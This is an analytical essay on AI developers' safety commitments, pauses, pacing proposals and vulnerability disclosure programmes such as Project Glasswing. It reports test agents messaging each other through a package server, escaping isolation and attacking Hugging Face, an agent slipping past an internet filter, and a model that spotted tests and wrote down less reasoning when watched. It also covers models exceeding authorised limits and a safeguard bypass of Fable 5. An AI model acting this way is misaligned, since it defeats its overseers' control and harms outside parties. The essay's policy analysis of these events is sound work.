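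The classifiers were manageable because researchers already had a working method, testers could attack each version and report back within days, and Anthropic could still sell its model as usual. Security against a determined state has none of these advantages. RAND considers its highest level of security impossible at present and expects that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The necessary restrictions would also slow down almost everyone who works with the model. Karnofsky expected state-proof security to require a long slowdown, which, unlike adding classifiers, might cause a company to fall behind its competitors.

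This left a gap in the protection. The classifiers screen a terrorist's requests to Claude, but a state that steals the weights can remove every safeguard. Anthropic excluded states at ASL-3 because they have their own weapons experts and so gain less from a model's advice. That reason weakens as models begin to offer help that even experts lack.

OpenAI is trying to prepare earlier for the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help experts create new threats. Before Astra's release, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out which obstacles such a model might remove, and it introduced three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below the warning level on all three. OpenAI now has a list of safeguards it is considering, but in its 2025 framework it again promises to halt development until it has specified what Critical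 safeguards would be. Unless it specifies them before a model reaches that level, it could end up in the same position as it did with Astra.

### What would have happened without the findings

No American law required Anthropic's protections, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out when they were first reported. The company might have built some filters anyway, to avoid a scandal or because many of its staff care about the danger, but Karnofsky's account suggests that they would have been weaker and less consistent.

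The result for Claude Opus 4 probably mattered less than the milder result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, it had already decided to protect its next top model. If it had waited for a model to cross the threshold, it would have had to delay the release or release the model without the classifiers. The later tests were useful mainly because they let Anthropic leave the protections off Sonnet 4. Similarly, the developer with safeguards ready in the earlier worked example gained from the test by learning which models didn't need them.

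The effect of the Astra finding is harder to separate from that of the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in had already led OpenAI to halt some training and tighten security before the company announced that Astra might be Critical. But some measures followed directly from the finding. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests in which its strongest models used tools, and on 7 August it extended this to everything Astra did with tools. It also imposed its strictest isolation rules on Astra because the model might be Critical. Without the finding, OpenAI would probably still have improved its security that summer, but would have had less reason to restrict what ordinary customers could do with Astra.

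## Pausing because of what a model can do

The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra let both companies go on developing and selling their models. A pause is a stronger response, because the company gives up some of that work for a time. What it achieves depends on which work stops:

| What stops | What this buys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Time to build safeguards against misuse, and time for defenders to prepare | Thieves can still take the weights, and the company can still use the model to build the next one |
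| Use inside the company | Protection from accidents in tests and research, and slower progress towards the next model | The weights still exist, and older models stay in use |
| Training of more capable models | A limit on what this company's models can do | Existing models, and everything that rivals do |
| Training by all the leading developers | Time that none of them can use to overtake the others | Developers outside the agreement |

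Holding back a release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. It also does little to slow the next model if the company still uses the unreleased one in its own research. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

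Delaying a release can still shrink a developer's lead over its competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

When one company stops alone, it gives other people extra time only until a rival reaches the same point. A joint slowdown could give them more, but American competition law is an obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so the companies might need the government to take part or Congress to pass an exemption.

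### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that if its models reached levels above ASL-3, the company would pause, perhaps for years, while it learned to protect its model weights from states. Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years.

Version 3.0 removed the obligation in February 2026 and turned the safeguards for each threshold into recommendations for the whole industry.

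Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity rather than pause too. He also thinks a pause would not persuade governments to act while the evidence of danger was still unclear. He expects most people would see it as "crying wolf", which could make a later warning less believable. He had also seen the prospect of a pause put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

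He also argues more generally that safety staff need cooperation from the rest of the company, and that a rule that does great commercial damage for a small gain in safety can turn colleagues against safety work altogether. He therefore wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He can imagine a future in which Anthropic's best choice is to pause alone to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company to commit to this before it knows what the evidence and the politics look like.

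Critics such as Habryka reply that a promise is useful only if it holds when keeping it requires sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before ever having to keep it, at a time when its leaders could see that they might soon have to.

Karnofsky replies that these policies were always first drafts. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he had compared them to an early version of a product that a company releases to find its faults. He suggested that critics judge a policy less by its rigor than by how often the company revised it and whether the company settled the questions it had left open. He also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the 2023 proposal, whose goals were to push companies to build protections, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

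Each side is right about a different use of the promise. The weapons filters show that a revisable goal can still lead a company to build safeguards. But rivals deciding whether they can safely slow down, and governments deciding whether they need a law, have to know what Anthropic will do when pausing becomes expensive. Anthropic's change of policy has also made similar promises from other companies harder to believe.

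In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a dispute over whether careful companies and countries should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", whatever their rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks, much depends on having people who care about safety inside AI companies, and a campaign for them to quit would leave those companies worse prepared. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations have succeeded in raising the alarm. He also thinks their positions differ less in practice than they seem to, since both men want a global pause.

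### What stopped OpenAI's work in 2026

The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were dangerous capability evaluations. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff were measuring the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off. In May, the agents (copies of a model that use tools and work through many steps alone) began messaging one another through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. In early July, they broke into Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a different, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents escaped, according to Holland & Knight.

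*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their isolated environment in late May, more than a month before the attack, and let the test run. Stopping the test would have required no new technology. OpenAI also did not apply the guardrails from its products to its internal tests, though its report says they would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

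One reason may be that nobody had time to look. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* says OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and staff struggled to keep up with the data. A rule that an escape automatically stops the test would have helped most here, because it doesn't depend on a busy employee deciding the escape is serious.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped using its leading models in its research systems for any task that could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a further halt, which OpenAI announced on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was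 still on hold. OpenAI said it did this because of the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It did not tell Reuters when the two weeks had begun.

Another halt followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

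Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was evidence about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), not its capabilities.

| What OpenAI stopped | Evidence behind the halt | What ended it |
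|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models with code or internet tools in research systems | The Hugging Face incident | A more restricted way to run code, and a check of each task before it resumed |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The incident and the early finding about Astra | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned training run of this kind | The incident and the early finding about Astra | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* |
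| Astra work that missed the new security rules, from 7 August | The finding that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI moved each task to a system that met the rules |
| Work with tools on the most capable models, in September | An incident during training, on one account | OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | OpenAI dropped the planned release, and by 1 December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra |

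The capability finding on its own led to the narrowest halt, since Astra work that met the new rules could continue. The broadest halts followed incidents, which show that something has already gone wrong, so the company doesn't have to argue about whether a test resembles the real world. However, the August pause was based on both kinds of evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have lasted with only one.

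Alignment tests have had mixed effects. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was stopped a few weeks later because it clearly failed to obey limits. Karnofsky feared that capability tests would follow the same pattern, with clear failures stopping a model and unclear results not stopping it.

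OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the conditions for resuming. Still, moving work to safer systems took a lot of engineering and delayed its research. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said the company would meet higher safety standards even when this affected "the pace of our internal development".

### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

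Before the break-in, Anthropic had already begun to talk about slowing the whole industry. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that help to create their successors, and called for developers to have the option to pause, which leaves open whether they should. The blog Tech Trenches says Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* (2026) also gives the opposing view that a pause would be dangerous, because people learn to defend against misuse by working with the technology.

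Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents somewhat more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face and no better aligned could take over much of the internet. Besides the embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, with a waiver from competition law. He also proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

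"Pacing" is now the usual name for such plans. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that pacing means choosing the speed of progress and adjusting it as conditions change, whereas a pause stops progress and later restarts it, possibly in a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack proposals no one has made and supporters can claim benefits no actual rule would produce.

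Amodei became more specific in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China.

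Amodei suggests a law that would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, submit to outside testing, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Developers would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

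The power to block models would be much broader than the one in a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that draft, as Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A test result like Zero Energy would be unlikely to meet that standard, because it isn't evidence of who is about to use the model or when.

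Anthropic also acted on its own, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would use the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. It is also trying the 14-day version of the waiting period. Work on alignment and security is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

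Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, as a risk to investors. The blog treats this as a sign that the November announcement was partly publicity. But the disclosure also makes the delay more believable because, as the blog accepts, a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble.

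### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated these delays with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives medians for two milestones, an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter measure that would cap the share of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. They estimate how far the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research done by AI speeds up sharply.

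| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to automated AI research, and 3.5–5 months to nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining starts 6 weeks late | Happens once, while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
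| Computing cap of 15% | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working while they wait, so they can start the later run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The shorter waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another. In both versions, it delays automated AI research by roughly the length of a single wait, and the later milestone by about twice that.

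Lifland stresses that these medians come from wide ranges, and he calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous. A wait that applied only to major new models, as Amodei proposes, would presumably delay progress less. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find these measures inadequate. But the ranking is plausible even if the exact figures are wrong, because a rule that slows research continuously should delay progress more than postponing one training run.

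Larsen and Dean illustrate their cap with a company that uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. To meet a 15% cap, the company would have to cut its capabilities share by more than three-quarters. It could use the freed computers for customers and safety research. To show compliance, it would log every job, classify each by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define, since some work makes models both safer and more capable.

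### Does a slowdown need a capability finding?

Larsen and Dean's cap would apply whatever the tests found. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block models, but it would need a reason to think that a particular model was dangerous. He would apply this power to models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Westover (2026) argues against a common version of this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under this version, a company would have to argue convincingly that its model won't cause harm or escape control, and would halt development if outside auditors were not persuaded. Karnofsky said he would recommend a similar regime if governments wanted it.

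Westover asks readers to imagine a magic box that always correctly predicts whether releasing a model would directly cause harm. He argues that even with this box, it would be a mistake to slow down only when it gave a warning. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous, and use them elsewhere. Waiting for a warning would also leave little time to negotiate with other countries, which have no reason to trust a company's promise to stop later. A company that makes a real sacrifice by slowing down now gives them better evidence that it is serious.

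Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects strong pressure to continue to lead auditors to approve weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He also warns that blocking models because of test results gives companies a reason to avoid tests that might get a model blocked. The public would then know less about what the models can do.

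For now, he prefers rules that don't depend on any single result, such as a six-month wait before a new model may help with AI research, or a limit on the computing power used for that research, perhaps 10% of what companies have at the end of 2026. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and other security failures are already enough evidence that full speed is unsafe. He still wants evidence to guide the overall speed of development, together with other considerations, rather than decisions about one model at a time.

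The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, defends the use of triggers. It would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage a company to move resources into safer research or wider use of existing AI only if the company crossed one of them. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain the institute's caution in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that automated research will speed up AI much, or that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. They therefore want measures that would do little harm if the danger never arrives, such as giving the government a better view of how far companies have automated their research.

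This is a sound reason to avoid a strict cap if the danger is unlikely. But a trigger fails if tests detect too late that a model has crossed the threshold, or if they leave the danger unclear. Westover's case is therefore strongest for measures with modest drawbacks, such as a waiting period, which can start before anyone settles the argument. He also lists a complete halt to AI research as a possibility, but justifying that loss would take more evidence that the danger is close.

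Both approaches would need new law. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing statute clearly lets the American government limit computing power for AI research. The Defense Production Act, for example, is meant to increase production. Even with a suitable statute, an agency would usually need 12 to 24 months to write the rule, and a single judge could then suspend it. A cap that had to start in January 2027 would therefore depend on companies adopting it voluntarily. The same delay would affect a rule with a trigger, so the Institute for Progress is right that governments should prepare before anyone crosses a threshold.

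Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, although he expects people to contest its judgements. He thinks this would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a waiting period for every new frontier model and letting the government stop the ones that look most dangerous.

### Would Chinese developers catch up?

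The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and read American research. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

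If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk therefore expects a delay to preserve the real gap between American and Chinese models, and perhaps widen it. The public might think the gap had narrowed, because the best American models would still be unreleased.

Limits on research are riskier for the American lead because they slow the leader's progress. But halving a company's computing power would cut its progress by less than half, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If each step took ten times as much, the company would fall back by only about a third of a step. China also has too few advanced chips to take full advantage of the slowdown. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

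Whether American companies would keep their lead depends on the size of the slowdown. Lifland estimates that the 60–90-day wait would delay automated AI research by about two months. That is well within the present lead, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. A strict computing cap would cause a year's delay, which is longer than the lead, so Chinese companies would end up five or six months ahead if they kept up their present pace. They would stay behind only if losing the Americans' help slowed them by about half a year or more. That is possible on ChinaTalk's figures, but the American lead would be far less secure because Chinese companies would keep everything they had already learned.

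Longer slowdowns therefore probably need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it requires so much cooperation between governments. Checking compliance would also be difficult. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one running an existing model. Inspectors carrying out Larsen and Dean's audits could tell the difference, but only if China let them see the records.

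The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-sided race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that is relevant to winning China's agreement. In one case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, showing Chinese developers evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could do more for a joint slowdown than tighter export controls. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence with Beijing.

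## Telling defenders and governments

When testers find a dangerous ability in one company's model, other companies will probably build models with the same ability within months. Some may release theirs with weak safeguards or publish the weights. If the first developer restricts its model and warns the people attackers would target, those people can use the intervening months to repair their systems. Governments can use the time to order repairs, prepare for attacks or decide whether they need new powers.

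### How long the warning lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimates that models with public weights trail the best models by about four months. AISI's estimate, which Haigh cited after Zero Energy, is four to six months. Anthropic was more optimistic in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, it expected many rivals to match the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos models within 6 to 12 months. All of these estimates are rough, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model's abilities immediately.

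To repair a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, the developer has to write a fix (a patch), and every user has to install the patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days to give the developer time, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. A developer who learned of a flaw that day could take until 6 July to patch it without breaking the convention. If models with public weights caught up with Mythos four to six months after the announcement, users would have one to three months to install the patch. That is plenty for a phone that updates itself, but it may not be enough for a hospital that has to test every change to its equipment. Users would have less time to install patches for flaws that testers found later.

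Organisations also need time to learn to fix security flaws faster. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes a directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that gives federal agencies three days to fix the most critical flaws. But the agencies have 180 days to fully implement the directive, about as long as the upper end of AISI's estimate.

### What Anthropic found and whom it told

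Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

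AISI's tests supported the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. According to Resilient Cyber, the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete both simulated attacks AISI was using at the time.

No if-then commitment covered this finding. Anthropic's policy had stopped mentioning cyber operations in February, so the company had to decide how to respond after seeing the results. It didn't think any company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, so it kept the model from the public and gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. As in the earlier worked example, a developer willing to withhold its model could benefit from a finding without a prior agreement.

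The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave model access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they had more warning than everyone else.

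At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. This kept attackers from learning about unpatched flaws, but a bank that found a flaw in widely used software couldn't warn another bank. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had objected that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic then changed the rules to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly.

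Soon after the announcement, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the treasury secretary called in the heads of large American banks to discuss Mythos. According to Quartz (2026), big banks with access to Mythos hurried to deal with the flaws it found and passed their findings to smaller banks without access. The banks already had regulators who could summon them and larger institutions that could share information, but a small water company may have neither.

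In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose partners, because repairing widely used software protects everyone who uses it. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and by June it had reached around 200.

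Anthropic widened access again in October by combining Glasswing with an older programme for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access. The first is for defensive work such as investigating break-ins, and the second adds authorised practice attacks. The third is for a few organisations, vetted by Anthropic and the US government together, that test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

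Anthropic tested how much each tier lets through by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage attacks five times each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. In the defensive tier they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. In the second tier they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times. It is important that Anthropic checks applicants properly, because a criminal who got into the second tier would have most of the model's ability.

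### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published that day, says that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them all.

Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them, so somebody still had to check each report before asking a volunteer to fix it urgently. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

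The published counts of repairs measure different things:

| What Anthropic or its partners counted | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 patched |
| Open-source flaws of any severity reported by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 patched |
| Verified flaws found by some of the partners from April to July, plus Anthropic's own from April to October | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 patches |
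| Every possible open-source flaw the models had suggested by 2 November | 37,966 | 217 marked as fixed |

The second row comes from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The third row's patch count comes from an Italian news report, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which adds that only 33 organisations supplied data. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check that, and one patch may fix several flaws, so the figures don't give an exact repair rate.

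The last row has attracted the most criticism. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, calls it "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The company found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and recorded only 15 more repairs. Poireault (2026) reported this as the result of Glasswing as a whole in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

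That comparison is too harsh. The 217 repairs exclude those that partners made to their own software, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos. The 37,966 figure is also the wrong baseline because it includes every suggestion the models made, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, 2026). The 217 repairs would be about 4% of the roughly 5,500 flaws that Anthropic said it had verified in open-source software. That share is still very low, and VulnCheck is right that the gap grew in the autumn.

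Owning the code seems to make the biggest difference to patching. In three weeks, companies used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who receive reports from strangers and can't hire more staff. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits in August for open-source security, including patching, according to TNW (2026). Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a person still has to review it.

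In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that sends findings to maintainers who sign up, without a human checking them first. This removes the wait for human review but gives maintainers more work. The team behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet judged the other nine.

Anthropic will also give developers less time to fix serious flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 the company will publish these flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will soon, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. VulnCheck's figures give this some support. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck takes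 to mean that other people were finding the same flaws first. But if a maintainer misses the shorter deadline, the flaw will become public with no patch available. That could easily happen, since Anthropic has just given maintainers an extra 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit.

It is hard to tell how many attacks the warning prevented, partly because nobody knows what attackers would have found by themselves. VulnCheck found 442 publicly recorded flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had used only two of them. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or defenders may have fixed them in time.

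### When repairs cause trouble

Hurried software fixes can cause failures. CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by The New York Times, says that Microsoft published more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, about ten times the usual number. In November, failures affected Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, American air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) within days of one another.

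Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the failures on organisations patching and upgrading old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The evidence for this is thin. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials had publicly tied only the NSA's failure to AI. Clayton said the agency was patching a flaw that people had found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase gave other explanations for their failures, and the aviation authority had not found the underlying cause of its own. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that all the failures had a single cause, but couldn't rule it out.

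Even one such failure is a reason to plan how to install patches as well as how to find flaws. An organisation that has to fix a flaw within three days needs a way to test the patch quickly and undo it if it breaks something. CISA, the US agency best placed to help, has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which proposed cutting its programmes by another $700 million.

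CNews also reports experts' view that most real attacks still use old flaws that organisations never fixed. If so, the most useful effect of a frightening finding may be to get people to install patches they already have, which is cheaper than searching for new flaws and doesn't require access to Mythos.

### Why the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring any foreign national from using either version without a licence.

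The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

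So the government acted mainly on a report about safeguards. It already knew the model could hack, because Anthropic had said so openly and officials had been discussing Mythos for weeks. That knowledge made the bypass seem urgent. If Fable had been a weak model, few people would have cared that someone could get around its filters.

The government has not published its evidence, and most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which was losing business. If the account is right, stopping Fable prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used other models to do the same thing. Officials may still have worried that a small flaw would lead to a bigger one. A brief suspension while experts checked the report would have been easier to justify than an order that covered allies and the company's own staff and stopped partners from using Mythos 5 for defence.

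The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters didn't think the department already had it. The department also used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify a worldwide restriction. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

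On 26 June, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

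Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft one that scores each bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first point. A score would help officials compare reports. The draft also covers what AI companies should do about a serious bypass, but not when a government should restrict a model, which official should decide, or how a company could get the restriction lifted.

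### What a government can do with a warning

Mythos changed American policy. President Trump's administration had resisted most rules for AI, but on 2 June he signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Mondaq attributes the change to models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can find and exploit serious flaws on their own.

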